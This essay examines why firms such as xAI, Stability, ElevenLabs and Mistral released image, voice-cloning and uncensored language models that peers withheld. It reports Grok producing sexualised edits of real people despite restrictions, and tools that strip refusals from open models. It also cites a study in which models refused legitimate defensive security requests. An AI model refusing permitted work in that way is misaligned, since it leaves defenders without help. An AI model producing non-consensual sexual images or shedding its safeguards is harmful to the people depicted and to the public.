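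Musk put the responsibility on users. He wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 14 January he said he was aware of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, that it produced pictures only when users asked for them, and that xAI fixed any bug that let people trick Grok. A week earlier, IWF analysts had reported finding sexualised images of girls aged 11 to 13 that users of a dark web forum attributed to Grok.

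Governments acted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January.

xAI's first response, on 9 January, was to limit picture requests on X to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X said it had stopped Grok's account there from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers as well, and would block such requests elsewhere in countries where the results were illegal. The restrictions did not work reliably. When Reuters reporters tested Grok afterwards with photographs of themselves and one another, it still produced sexualised edits in most of their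 first attempts, even when they said that the person had not agreed. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused similar requests.

### How the two firms answer the six questions

| Question | Stability AI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did it expect less harm than its peers? | Yes, at least overall | Unclear |
| Did it want the same outcome? | Partly; it valued open access more | Partly; it valued freedom from restrictions more |
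| Did it know of its peers' restraint and engage with their reasons? | Yes, though it said little about sexual images | It knew, and advertised the difference |
| Would it have acted on its peers' estimate? | Uncertain | Probably |
| Was its peers' restraint about harm? | Partly; they also had products to protect | Largely, along with legal risk |
| Did events bear out its judgement? | Partly | No |

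Stability is the harder case to classify. Mostaque predicted, apparently sincerely, that the benefits would far outweigh the harm, and the next version of the model shows that he could be persuaded of a particular danger. Both fit the curse, but his objection to control by a few companies didn't depend on that prediction, and the release helped rescue his company's finances. If OpenAI had convinced him in August 2022 that offenders would adopt the model, he might have delayed it to remove sexual pictures from the training data, but it seems unlikely that he would have kept it closed.

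The overall value of Stability's release is still disputed because there is no common scale for weighing the drawing tools and the research against the abuse. Other developers would probably have published a comparable model before long, so Stability deserves less of both the credit and the blame. Mostaque was too optimistic about sexual images, since neither public scepticism nor the developers' countermeasures had negated the harm by 2026.

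Error explains less of xAI's conduct. By December 2025 it had evidence from three years of open image generators and, since August, from its own product. CNN reported that Musk had long been unhappy about what he saw as excessive censorship of Grok, which suggests a difference in values. xAI also stood to gain, since the pictures drew attention to Grok and X, and its first restriction limited the feature to paying users. It could have switched the feature off on the first day without having to recall anything from users' computers, but it tightened the rules only as governments began to threaten penalties.

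## Why did start-ups sell voice cloning that Adobe, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI had held back?

When xAI loosened Grok's rules, people had been misusing image generators for three years. The founders of ElevenLabs, a London start-up, had less evidence to go on when they opened a voice-cloning service to the public in January 2023. Adobe had demonstrated voice cloning in 2016 but never sold it, and Microsoft had described a cloning model earlier that month without releasing it. OpenAI had also built one but hadn't announced it. Meta and OpenAI did not say publicly that they were withholding voice cloning until ElevenLabs was already selling it.

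### How a model copies a voice

A voice-cloning model learns from recordings of many people, each paired with a transcript, to predict the sounds a particular speaker would make when reading a given text. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that its model then needs only a 15-second sample of a new speaker and a transcript of that sample. Like Stable Diffusion, it starts with random noise and refines it, until it sounds like that person reading the new text. Users don't have to retrain the model for each voice, so they can clone a stranger's voice in seconds from a clip found online.

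Developers have greatly reduced the length of the sample.

| System | Year | Sample | Access at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe VoCo | 2016 | 20 minutes | Demonstration only |
| ElevenLabs | 2023 | 5 seconds to a minute | Anyone, free |
| Meta Voicebox | 2023 | 2 seconds | Research paper only |
| OpenAI Voice Engine | 2024 | 15 seconds | A few partners |
| Microsoft VALL-E 2 | 2024 | 3 seconds | Research paper only |
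| Google Gemini 3.8 TTS | 2026 | 30 seconds | Users who pass a consent check |

Longer samples can give better results. The Decoder found VALL-E 2 audibly better with ten seconds of speech than with three. ElevenLabs announced that five seconds was enough, but on its website it asked for more than a minute.

### What the four companies withheld

At its conference in San Diego in November 2016, Adobe showed VoCo, audio-editing software that could add words the speaker had never said (Klier, 2016, *Adobe Showcases Speech Synthesis App VoCo*). The presenter, Zeyu Jin, said Adobe knew about the legal and ethical problems and was working on protections such as watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify audio as artificial. GXpress, a trade publication, called the demonstration "an open challenge to rogue operators". Adobe never released VoCo. Fear of misuse may not have been the only reason,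 because Adobe shows experimental features at this event every year without promising to sell them. By 2017, a Montreal start-up, Lyrebird, was demonstrating voice cloning from one minute of audio.

Microsoft followed its first VALL-E model with VALL-E 2 in 2024. It suggested that the model could help people with aphasia, a language disorder often caused by a stroke, or ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. But it called the model "purely a research project" and said it had no plans to put it in a product or give the public access. The researchers worried that people would imitate others without their consent. The same statement was still on Microsoft's demonstration page in July 2026.

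Meta gave a similar reason for withholding Voicebox in June 2023. In a statement quoted by The Independent, it said it was keeping the model and code private for now because people might misuse them. The Stack pointed out that Meta had released its LLaMA language models to researchers only four months earlier, and that its chief executive was promoting open AI. Withholding Voicebox went against that policy, which makes the stated reason more believable.

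OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022. It used the model for ChatGPT's spoken replies in September 2023, and that November it began selling developers six preset voices based on recordings of professional actors. In March 2024 it revealed that the model could also copy other voices and that a small group of partners was testing this. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) says any wide release should include a check that the speaker has knowingly agreed and a "no-go voice list" to block imitations of prominent people. OpenAI also urged banks to stop using customers' voices to verify their identity.

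By holding back voice cloning, OpenAI gave up only the income from cloning. It was already earning money from the same model through its preset voices.

### Abuse within a week

Piotr Dabkowski, a former Google engineer, and Mati Staniszewski, who had worked at the data company Palantir, founded ElevenLabs in 2022. They had grown up in Poland, where badly dubbed American films often frustrated them, according to a16z, a venture capital firm that invested in the company. They wanted to translate speech into any language in the speaker's own voice, but began by selling narration to authors, publishers and game developers who couldn't afford voice actors. ElevenLabs (2023) set out these plans when it launched the service on 23 January, and did not mention misuse.

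By the following Sunday, users of the message board 4chan were posting fake celebrity recordings. Motherboard reporter Joseph Cox found a voice like the actor Emma Watson's reading from *Mein Kampf*, and one like the commentator Ben Shapiro's making racist remarks about a congresswoman. One of the posts linked to ElevenLabs, which suggested that the clips had been made with its software. The Verge then tried the service and quickly produced a fake recording of President Biden announcing an invasion of Russia (*4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech*, 2023). Fortune (2023) described another clip, in which Bill Gates appeared to say that the Covid vaccine causes AIDS.

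On Twitter that Monday, ElevenLabs said people were overwhelmingly using its service for good purposes, but that it was seeing more misuse. It considered asking for identity documents or checking every cloning request by hand. By Wednesday it had announced lighter measures. It would stop free users from cloning voices, ban accounts reported for harmful content, and offer a tool to detect audio made with its own model.

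Paying by card doesn't prove that a customer owns the voice, but it helps the company find an abuser afterwards. Dabkowski told TIME that ElevenLabs could trace every clip, which made misusing the service "like using a gun that is connected to the internet". Hany Farid, who studies fake media at the University of California, Berkeley, said the company had been reckless. He told Warzel that it could have launched much more safely, though he thought that "would have been less effective for them" (*ElevenLabs Is Building an Army of Voice Clones*, 2024).

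### How investors valued the firm

The abuse does not seem to have put off customers or investors. ElevenLabs had more than a million registered users by June 2023, according to AIwire's *ElevenLabs Launches New Generative Voice AI Products, Announces $19M Series A Round* (2023). Its first investors valued it at $9 million in 2022. The valuation rose to $1.1 billion in January 2024, $11 billion in February 2026 and $22 billion that September. *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports annual recurring revenue of $700 million.

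The larger firms' restraint gave ElevenLabs an opening in voice cloning, but cloning explains only part of its growth. ElevenLabs (2026) says that 55% of its revenue now comes from large organisations and that much of its growth is in automated agents that talk to those organisations' customers. An insurer that wants a machine to answer the phone can usually use a preset voice, and OpenAI has sold those since 2023, so ElevenLabs had to compete with the larger firms for much of the rest of its business.

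### Restored voices and cheaper narration

People who have lost their speech have some of the strongest reasons to want a voice clone. Doctors at a health system affiliated with Brown University used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, with only the audio from a video made for a school project. A system like VoCo, which needed 20 minutes of speech, would have been little use to someone who fell ill before making a long recording.

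Voice Engine's other testers included Livox, which gives people who cannot speak a choice of natural-sounding voices in several languages, and Dimagi, which used the model to train community health workers in Swahili and in Sheng, an informal language spoken in Kenya. These examples come from OpenAI and its partners, and they are better evidence of what the technology can do than of how many people it helps. They also show that a developer can provide some of the benefits of voice cloning without opening it to everyone.

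But an open service also helps people who have no connection to the partners a developer would choose under restricted access. ElevenLabs has served patients as well as publishers. In July 2024 Jennifer Wexton, an American congresswoman with a degenerative brain disease, addressed the House of Representatives in a version of her old voice that ElevenLabs had made. Open services also let writers without much money turn their books into audiobooks, and help video makers reach audiences in other languages.

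### The Biden robocall

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters there received a phone call in which a voice like President Biden's told them not to vote in the primary. A political consultant who had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals for the Democratic nomination, was responsible for the call. GZERO Media reports that the audio came from ElevenLabs. The company suspended the account used to make it and in February tightened its policy on impersonating public figures. Fortune (2024) noted that ElevenLabs had announced its billion-dollar valuation earlier in the week the suspension became public.

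ElevenLabs's payment rule had been in force for almost a year by then, but it did not prevent the call. The incident helped change the law. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* mentions that the Federal Communications Commission declared AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal that February. The following month, OpenAI announced that it was holding back Voice Engine and cited the election year as one of its concerns.

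### How much fraud involves cloned voices?

The newest official American figures on AI-related fraud are for 2025, the first year the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted it separately. The center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land. That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion that victims reported losing to all internet crime. AARP, which represents older Americans, says older adults lost $352 million of the AI-related total.

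Cloned voices seem to account for only a small part of these losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million to investment scams. In the best-known kind of voice fraud, the distress call, a criminal imitates a relative who urgently needs money. Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to distress scams that involved AI, less than 1% of the AI-related total.

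The true figure is probably higher. Many victims never report a fraud, and those who do may not realise that the voice was artificial. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". Criminals may also use cloned voices in investment scams, such as fake celebrity videos, and those losses would not be counted under distress calls. Financial losses don't capture all the harm to someone who believes for an hour that their child has been kidnapped.

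Nobody can tell from the FBI's totals how much fraud ElevenLabs or any other product caused. Victims rarely know which software a caller used, and most people don't record their phone calls, so there is usually no clip for ElevenLabs to trace. The security company Recorded Future (2023) found that tools such as ElevenLabs made impersonation easier for inexperienced criminals, which could plausibly increase fraud.

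### Consent checks and open models

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, tried to clone voices from publicly available recordings with six services. Four, including ElevenLabs, had no technical way to ensure that the speaker had agreed, and relied on users to confirm that they had the right to copy the voice. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, had made misuse harder. ElevenLabs had a stronger check for clones made from long recordings. Warzel, who uploaded a few hours of podcasts, had to read phrases aloud within a short time to show that the voice was his.

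A service can add such checks later. Resemble AI published the weights of a cloning model called Chatterbox two months after the test, and the Chinese company Alibaba followed in January 2026 with one that can clone a voice from three seconds of audio. Anyone can run these models privately without proving consent. Chatterbox adds a watermark to its output, but a user who controls the software can leave that step out. Dabkowski told TIME that he considered open-source voice tools a bigger concern than his own company's service. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but nobody can trace a clip from an open model to a customer's account.

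Microsoft had refused to let the public try VALL-E 2, but in August 2025 it published VibeVoice, an open model with a similar ability that could imitate several speakers in a long conversation. In early September it removed the code after discovering that people were using it in ways the company had not intended. Copies that users had already made stayed in circulation, and the licence allowed people to share them, so Microsoft couldn't recall the model. A company's restraint over one model is therefore a poor guide to what its other teams will do.

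### Did the cautious firms start selling clones?

OpenAI also came to offer voice cloning, but on stricter terms than ElevenLabs. In December 2025 it announced wider access to the feature, now called Custom Voices, but only for eligible customers who applied through its sales staff (Salama, 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice*). The speaker must record a fixed sentence giving consent, and the voice in that recording must match the sample being cloned. Each organisation can make at most 20 clones, according to OpenAI's instructions for developers. Anyone with access to OpenAI's API can create an invented voice from a written description, but may not ask for an imitation of a named person.

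These rules closely follow what OpenAI asked for in 2024. They may be less effective now than they would have been then, because an impersonator could try to fake the consent sentence with another cloning tool.

Google added cloning in September 2026, also with a consent check (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*). Adobe's VoCo, Microsoft's VALL-E 2 and Meta's Voicebox remain unreleased, but their makers have found narrower uses for voice cloning. Microsoft sells clones to approved business customers through its cloud service and requires a recorded statement from the speaker. Meta dubs creators' videos in their own voices, and Adobe previewed a similar tool in 2023.

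### Was ElevenLabs too optimistic, or in a hurry?

ElevenLabs and the companies that held back wanted voice cloning for much the same purposes. OpenAI's partners used Voice Engine to translate videos and help patients, and ElevenLabs promoted its own service for both. There is little sign that their values differed the way those of Clearview's founders and Google did. They disagreed mainly about how much protection a cloning service needs before it opens to the public, and OpenAI eventually judged cloning with consent checks acceptable.

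ElevenLabs seems to have expected less harm than its peers did. It launched a free service with almost no limits, then introduced restrictions nine days later. Had it foreseen the abuse, it could have charged for cloning from the start and avoided much of the bad publicity. This looks like the kind of error that the unilateralist's curse predicts, although wanting to attract users quickly would also explain the free access.

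At first, the founders could learn from only part of their peers' reasoning. VoCo had been public for six years, and Adobe's presenter had talked on stage about the problem of misuse. But Voice Engine was still secret, so they couldn't have learned from OpenAI's decision to hold it back. By April 2024 they did know OpenAI's reasons. ElevenLabs kept selling voice cloning, and Fortune (2024) reported that Staniszewski responded to those reasons by pointing to the company's checks on its customers and its rules on disclosure.

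Staniszewski would probably have sold voice cloning even if he had accepted OpenAI's estimate of the danger. He told Warzel that ElevenLabs had two or three years to get ahead of the big players, after which it would be "very hard to compete". OpenAI could wait for better safeguards because cloning was a small part of its business, while a start-up that had raised $2 million needed customers. If OpenAI had shared its concerns in January 2023, ElevenLabs might have added payment and consent checks before launching, but it's hard to imagine the company waiting until December 2025.

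Adobe, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI held back largely because of the harm voice cloning could do, though a large company would also have suffered more than a start-up from a scandal over a faked president's voice in an election year. Both sides have turned out to be partly right. ElevenLabs was wrong to think it could open cloning to everyone without checks, and the robocall showed that its first corrections were too weak. But reported losses from cloned-voice distress calls are still small compared with losses from other kinds of fraud, and cloning has given some patients their voices back.

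## Why do some developers release language models without refusals?

ElevenLabs launched with almost no safeguards and added some after people abused its service. Some language model developers object to safeguards on principle, or at least to the refusals that most companies build in. They publish models that will answer almost anything, and thousands of these are now free to download.

### How a model learns to refuse

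A refusal is a reply in which a model declines a request, such as one for bomb-making instructions. Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant by training it further on sample questions and answers. If some of the answers are refusals, the model learns when to refuse and how to word a refusal. Some developers then add reinforcement learning, which rewards the replies they prefer. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company trained the model on examples of reasoning about its refusal policy, then used reinforcement learning on harmless and harmful requests to help it better distinguish between them.

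That boundary is hard to get right. In *Uncensored Models*, Eric Hartford, who publishes models without refusals, quotes a training example for WizardLM, an open model. The user asks the model to imagine it is a spy and hide the words "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations, and the sample answer is a refusal to help with espionage. A model that learns from such examples may refuse harmless puzzles. Hartford adds that many open models learned ChatGPT's refusals because their makers used ChatGPT to write the training data.

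People call a model "uncensored" if it answers requests that most others decline. Some of these models refused such requests until someone altered them, while others never learned to refuse.

### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a researcher who explains AI papers on YouTube, released a model he called "the most horrible model on the internet". He had trained GPT-J, a model EleutherAI published in 2021, on threads from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, where many users post racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages. He then let bots running the model post on the same board as if they were people. They wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, according to The Gradient (2022).

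Other researchers had already built hate speech generators to help train software that detects hate speech. The Gradient lists four such projects and notes that none released a model, whereas Kilcher let anyone download his.

Kilcher argued that the model could be useful for research, and noted that it had scored slightly better than GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness. But all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part of that test, so The Gradient argued that the result meant little. Kilcher had originally planned a paper on whether the board's users would notice the bots. He later described the project to The Verge as a "prank".

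In a discussion titled *Decision to Post* on the model's download page, Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, objected that no ethics board would approve an experiment that exposed teenagers to machine-made hate speech without their consent. Kilcher asked for one concrete example of harm that people couldn't have caused with GPT-2 or a list of swear words, and said that users of the message board expect bots and foul language. Some of his supporters thought the experiment would alert people to what such models could do.

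His question was fair, but he asked it within days of the release, when few harms could have come to light. He also left out the difference in effort, since his model produced hate speech without further training.

Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University wrote a public statement against Kilcher that 360 people had signed by 5 July, including staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta. Liang and Reich (2022) accept that someone could have a reasonable case for training a model on toxic speech, for example to detect it, but they condemn Kilcher for deploying the bots.

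Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face, which hosted the model, before the release, but the company's feature for restricting access wasn't ready. After an internal debate, Hugging Face let the model stay up as long as its page carried warnings, and switched off the tool for trying it in a browser. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, thought the model could help researchers study such communities, though Fortune (2022) quotes him calling the bot experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". On 7 June the company rushed out the access restrictions, and soon afterwards blocked downloads altogether. People had already downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and some had posted copies elsewhere.

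### Hartford's argument

Hartford made the best-known case for uncensored models in 2023. He thinks people should be able to choose one, though he concedes that refusals suit a popular public chatbot and that spreading instructions for bombs is not a worthy goal.

One of his reasons is that cultures and political factions differ. He considers ChatGPT's refusals and opinions broadly American and progressive, and says that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve their own model, which they could build by adding their rules to a model that has none. He also argues that refusals get in the way of legitimate uses, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it, erotic roleplay or satisfying curiosity. Finally, he writes, "It's my computer, it should do what I want," and argues that owners should control a model as they do a toaster or a knife.

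A reader questioned whether Hartford could remove bias from a model without replacing it with his own. Hartford's ownership of his computer also supports his right to decide how a model on it responds, but it doesn't settle whether he should give the altered model to everyone else, including people who want to hurt somebody.

### Mistral and xAI

Two well-funded companies took up parts of this argument within months. In September 2023 the French start-up Mistral AI released the weights of its first model, Mistral 7B, as a file that users share directly with one another, so no single website could take it down. The researcher Paul Röttger tested the model with 178 questions. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* reported that the model gave advice on murder and suicide, though it still refused some requests. Röttger's main complaint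 was that Mistral had said nothing about safety. The company then added a note that the model had no "moderation mechanism".

Arthur Mensch, one of Mistral's founders, said in October that releasing the model without refusals "was not a mistake". In Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), he compares the model to a programming language, which can be used to write malware or ordinary software. He argued that the people who build an application should make it safe, and that Mistral should give them the tools to do so. Mistral later sold developers one such tool, a filter that sorts text into nine categories, which it announced in *Mistral Moderation API* (2024).

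Mistral AI's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) presents open models as a way to fight "censorship and bias" and as an alternative to an "AI oligopoly". It adds that businesses can set their own guardrails instead of depending on a supplier's choices. It is hard to tell how much of this is principle and how much is marketing, because an adjustable model was what Mistral had to offer against larger American rivals.

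xAI made fewer refusals a selling point. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) promised that the chatbot would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems" and serve people of all political views. The same announcement limited this freedom to what the law allows and promised safeguards against catastrophic misuse.

Grok's text models refuse some requests. Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), they should decline when a user clearly intends a crime that could severely harm others. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) also describes filters that block requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. xAI's written policy for text was more cautious than its conduct with Grok's image tool.

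### Harm, authority and the cost of refusing

Hartford, Mensch and their critics disagree about whether uncensored answers lead to more fraud, violence or abuse. This is a factual question, which a developer could get wrong in the way the unilateralist's curse describes. They also disagree about who should have the authority to decide what a model answers, as Stability AI's founder did with his critics, and forecasts of misuse can't settle that question.

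They also disagree about whether refusals themselves do harm. Researchers can count how often a model refuses legitimate requests, but the count doesn't measure how much each refusal matters. Two people who agree that a model refuses a tenth of requests for erotic stories may disagree about whether this harms anyone.

### How many there are, and what people use them for

Two studies counted the uncensored models on Hugging Face and reached similar totals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found 11,635 uploaded between January 2024 and March 2026. In both studies, at least 70% were copies of other uncensored models, compressed to run more easily on home computers. Excluding these copies leaves roughly 3,000 originals in each study.

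The number of new original models without refusals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 from November 2025, after a new tool had made refusals easier to remove. Taking down an original achieves little because each has 2.4 copies on average, many of them on other people's accounts.

Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, but the ten most popular models had about 85 million between them, nearly half of all downloads in the study. Seven of the ten came from Mistral or EleutherAI, including the original Mistral 7B, which had about 20 million. Many people presumably downloaded these because they were good, free models, so the figures are weak evidence of demand for answers that other models refuse.

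Developers' descriptions of their models are a better guide to purpose. In the study by Lin and colleagues, developers advertised about 30% of the models for erotic or similarly adult roleplay and under 4% for hacking. Of 52 websites that ran on such models, 37 offered adult roleplay. One of them, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users and sold subscriptions from $19.99 a month. Its users had written roleplay prompts involving child sexual abuse, and the site removed some of them.

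10a Labs looked instead at 1,643 applications whose code programmers had shared on GitHub. General chatbots made up 37% and security tools 16%. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers had designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. That share is a rough estimate, because an AI model did the sorting and nobody checked its accuracy. Hartford's Dolphin models powered 30% of the applications.

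### Do they tell people more than a search engine would?

Defenders of uncensored models often say that the answers are already on the web. When Elon Musk shared a screenshot of Grok explaining how to make cocaine, he noted that anyone could find the same information by searching. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, calls AI an information retrieval system similar to a search engine, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a republished NPR report.

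Lin and colleagues found that uncensored models answered about 68% to 78% of harmful test requests, compared with 13% to 21% for the models they were made from. But Weidmann's argument depends on whether someone with an uncensored model can do more damage than someone with a search engine, and neither Lin and colleagues nor 10a Labs tested that.

Search engines also steer people away from some answers. 404 Media found that a Google search for how to kill one's wife led first to a domestic violence hotline, while Mistral 7B suggested methods. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, worries less about information than about encouragement, which a page of search results doesn't give. He told NPR that some altered models respond to a bomb plan with cheerful praise, which could push an isolated person further.

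The evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal. According to the NPR report, someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building. Researchers usually learn of such cases only when users talk about them.

### Security workers and political speech

People who defend computer networks have some of the best evidence against refusals. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests that students made to AI models during an American competition to protect live systems from professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. They refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malware and 43.8% of requests to make a system harder to attack.

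Defenders have to use the same words as attackers. Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of others. They also refused 21.8% of requests in which students explained that they had permission, compared with 11.6% of those without an explanation. The explanation was part of the reason, because removing it from the same requests lowered the rate to 13.7%. Attackers often claim permission too, so there is some reason for a model not to rely on a claim it can't check.

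Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals burden defenders more than attackers, who can switch to an uncensored model. This is a strong objection to refusing routine defensive work, but it is weaker where the best models are much more capable than anything attackers can download. The three models in the study date from 2024, and later ones may refuse less.

Refusals can also affect political speech. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) warns that when a model declines to criticise politicians or governments, it may suppress expression in every product built on it, often without users realising. The warning supports Hartford's complaint that a few companies' choices reach everyone, but it is a reason to fix particular refusals rather than remove them all.

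### Did they underestimate the harm?

Kilcher's case comes closest to the unilateralist's curse. He disputed his critics' estimate, accepting that more information always has some effect but doubting that the effect was significant here. Yet The Gradient found no discussion of possible harms in the project's written messages on his Discord server, although people there had expected AI ethics researchers to object. This makes it less likely that he weighed the objections and honestly reached a different answer. He earned no advertising money from the video, but it became one of his most popular.

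Hartford and Mensch knew why their peers trained models to refuse, and neither justified his decision by predicting less misuse. Hartford grants that some answers are dangerous but holds the user responsible. Mensch didn't deny that Mistral 7B would explain how to make a bomb, but he held whoever built an application on it responsible. Both would probably have released their models even if they had accepted their peers' estimate of the harm, so their decisions reflect different values more than error. xAI trains Grok to refuse in the most dangerous cases, so it seems to share its peers' view of those, but it differs over questions that are merely offensive or politically sensitive.

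The companies that held back had mixed motives too. Hartford points out that refusals protect a company politically, legally and in its public relations, so a refusal doesn't show that the company thought an answer harmful. Large companies' caution also left customers for others to serve. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a version of Dolphin from Hartford and advertises it as uncensored. The roleplay websites also charge for something many larger companies have chosen not to offer.

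Events have not clearly proved either side right. Nobody has traced a serious injury to GPT-4chan, although Oakden-Rayner received a stream of hateful messages after criticising it, and Kilcher condemned those messages. 10a Labs found malicious applications built on uncensored models, but its findings don't show how many victims these applications have had or whether their makers would have managed without uncensored models.

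## Who launched chatbots and personal agents first, and why had others waited?

Many of the refusals that Eric Hartford objected to originated with ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Google and Anthropic also had working chatbots by then but had not released them. Three years later Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published OpenClaw, a free program that lets an AI model operate a person's computer and online accounts. Steinberger thinks large companies would have been too worried to make it, but there is much less evidence that anyone was holding back such a program.

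### What Google was afraid of

Google's chatbot ran on LaMDA, a language model for conversation. In May 2022 the company announced AI Test Kitchen, a public trial of LaMDA, but kept the full chatbot internal. Chief executive Sundar Pichai recalled in an April 2026 interview, reported by PPC Land, that the internal version was "a lot more toxic". He said Google may have had a higher bar for quality than others, after years of carefully measuring its search results.

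Meta had withdrawn its Galactica demo under criticism two weeks before ChatGPT came out, so Google had a recent example of the criticism a large company could face. At a staff meeting in December, employees asked whether Google had missed its chance. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. They worried that the chatbot would give answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. Gizmodo's account of the meeting contrasted Google with start-ups that had little to lose.

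Google also had a business reason to wait, though its executives didn't mention it at the time. Bouchard, who writes a blog about AI, suggests that Google feared a chatbot would draw people away from its search engine, which earned about $175 billion a year. Losing even 1% of that would have cost Google about $1.75 billion a year.

Some of the delay was neglect rather than restraint. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford University, Google co-founder Brin (2025) said that the company hadn't taken its own research on language models very seriously and had spent too little on the computing power to develop it. He also said that Google had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things".

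### Why Anthropic kept Claude to itself

Anthropic was a start-up of about 50 people, with no search business or famous name to protect. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the reason in general terms. The company did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and it tried to be careful about demonstrating the most advanced ones, even when it published no research on them.

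Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Perrigo in *Inside Anthropic*, a profile for TIME, that he had waited because he wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he said, "but it's not totally clear-cut." In a February 2026 podcast quoted by NDTV, he said that waiting had probably gained the world a few months and lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

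Anthropic published this account only after ChatGPT had succeeded, when it had reason to present a missed opportunity as a principled choice. Holding the model back also earned it some credit with many people in AI safety, who, Perrigo writes, saw the decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety above money. A company of 50 might have struggled to serve millions of users anyway. But Anthropic did have the model, and giving up a large market is stronger evidence of a motive than a statement alone.

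### What OpenAI expected from ChatGPT

OpenAI did not expect to start a race, because it did not expect many people to use ChatGPT. Willison (2023) quotes a report that some employees bet on how many users it would attract in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT passed a million in five days. Employees called it a "low-key research preview", and many who weren't directly involved, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the launch.

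OpenAI nearly didn't release the chatbot. According to a 2023 Forbes article quoted by Willison (2025), the company shelved it that autumn to work on assistants for particular fields, and its president, Greg Brockman, said nobody there had thought the chatbot very useful. OpenAI changed its mind in November, after the specialised assistants failed to catch on with its own staff and Stable Diffusion had set off widespread interest in AI.

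Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, a Reuters story from June 2026, gives a more competitive reason for the change. Four people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023 with its next model, GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to release one as fast as possible. They had it ready in two weeks.

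The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI could have had several reasons to revive a shelved project. Anthropic withheld Claude to avoid a race, but if the Reuters account is right, this failed because news of the project leaked and OpenAI hurried to get ahead of a launch that Anthropic had decided against. Nothing in the story suggests that Altman knew of that decision. If Anthropic had announced that it was holding Claude back, Altman might have felt less pressure, or he might have seen an even better opportunity.

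OpenAI (2022) gave a different public explanation, saying it was releasing ChatGPT to get feedback from users and learn about its strengths and weaknesses. VentureBeat quoted the company as calling the launch the latest step in its "iterative deployment", the gradual approach it had taken with DALL-E 2 earlier that year. OpenAI had been much more cautious with GPT-2 in 2019.

OpenAI probably thought the risk to users was low. It had trained ChatGPT to refuse inappropriate requests, and developers could already use models from the same series. The launch added a free chat interface to an existing ability. Altman's announcement called it an early demo with many limitations, so OpenAI knew about the errors that worried Google. It expected people to forgive them in a research preview.

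OpenAI was willing to release a chatbot because it believed the risk was low and wanted to learn from the public. It did so in November rather than March because it feared being overtaken.

### How rivals changed course within four months

Google reacted first. Firstpost's *ChatGPT has forced Google to rethink its AI strategy* reports that the company declared a "code red" in December and brought back its founders, Brin and Larry Page, to help. According to a presentation that The New York Times reviewed, Google created a fast track for approving AI products, called the "Green Lane," and planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. A Google spokeswoman told Fortune (2023) that the company was still testing its technology internally to make sure it was helpful and safe.

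| Date | Company | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI | Launches ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Google | Declares a "code red" |
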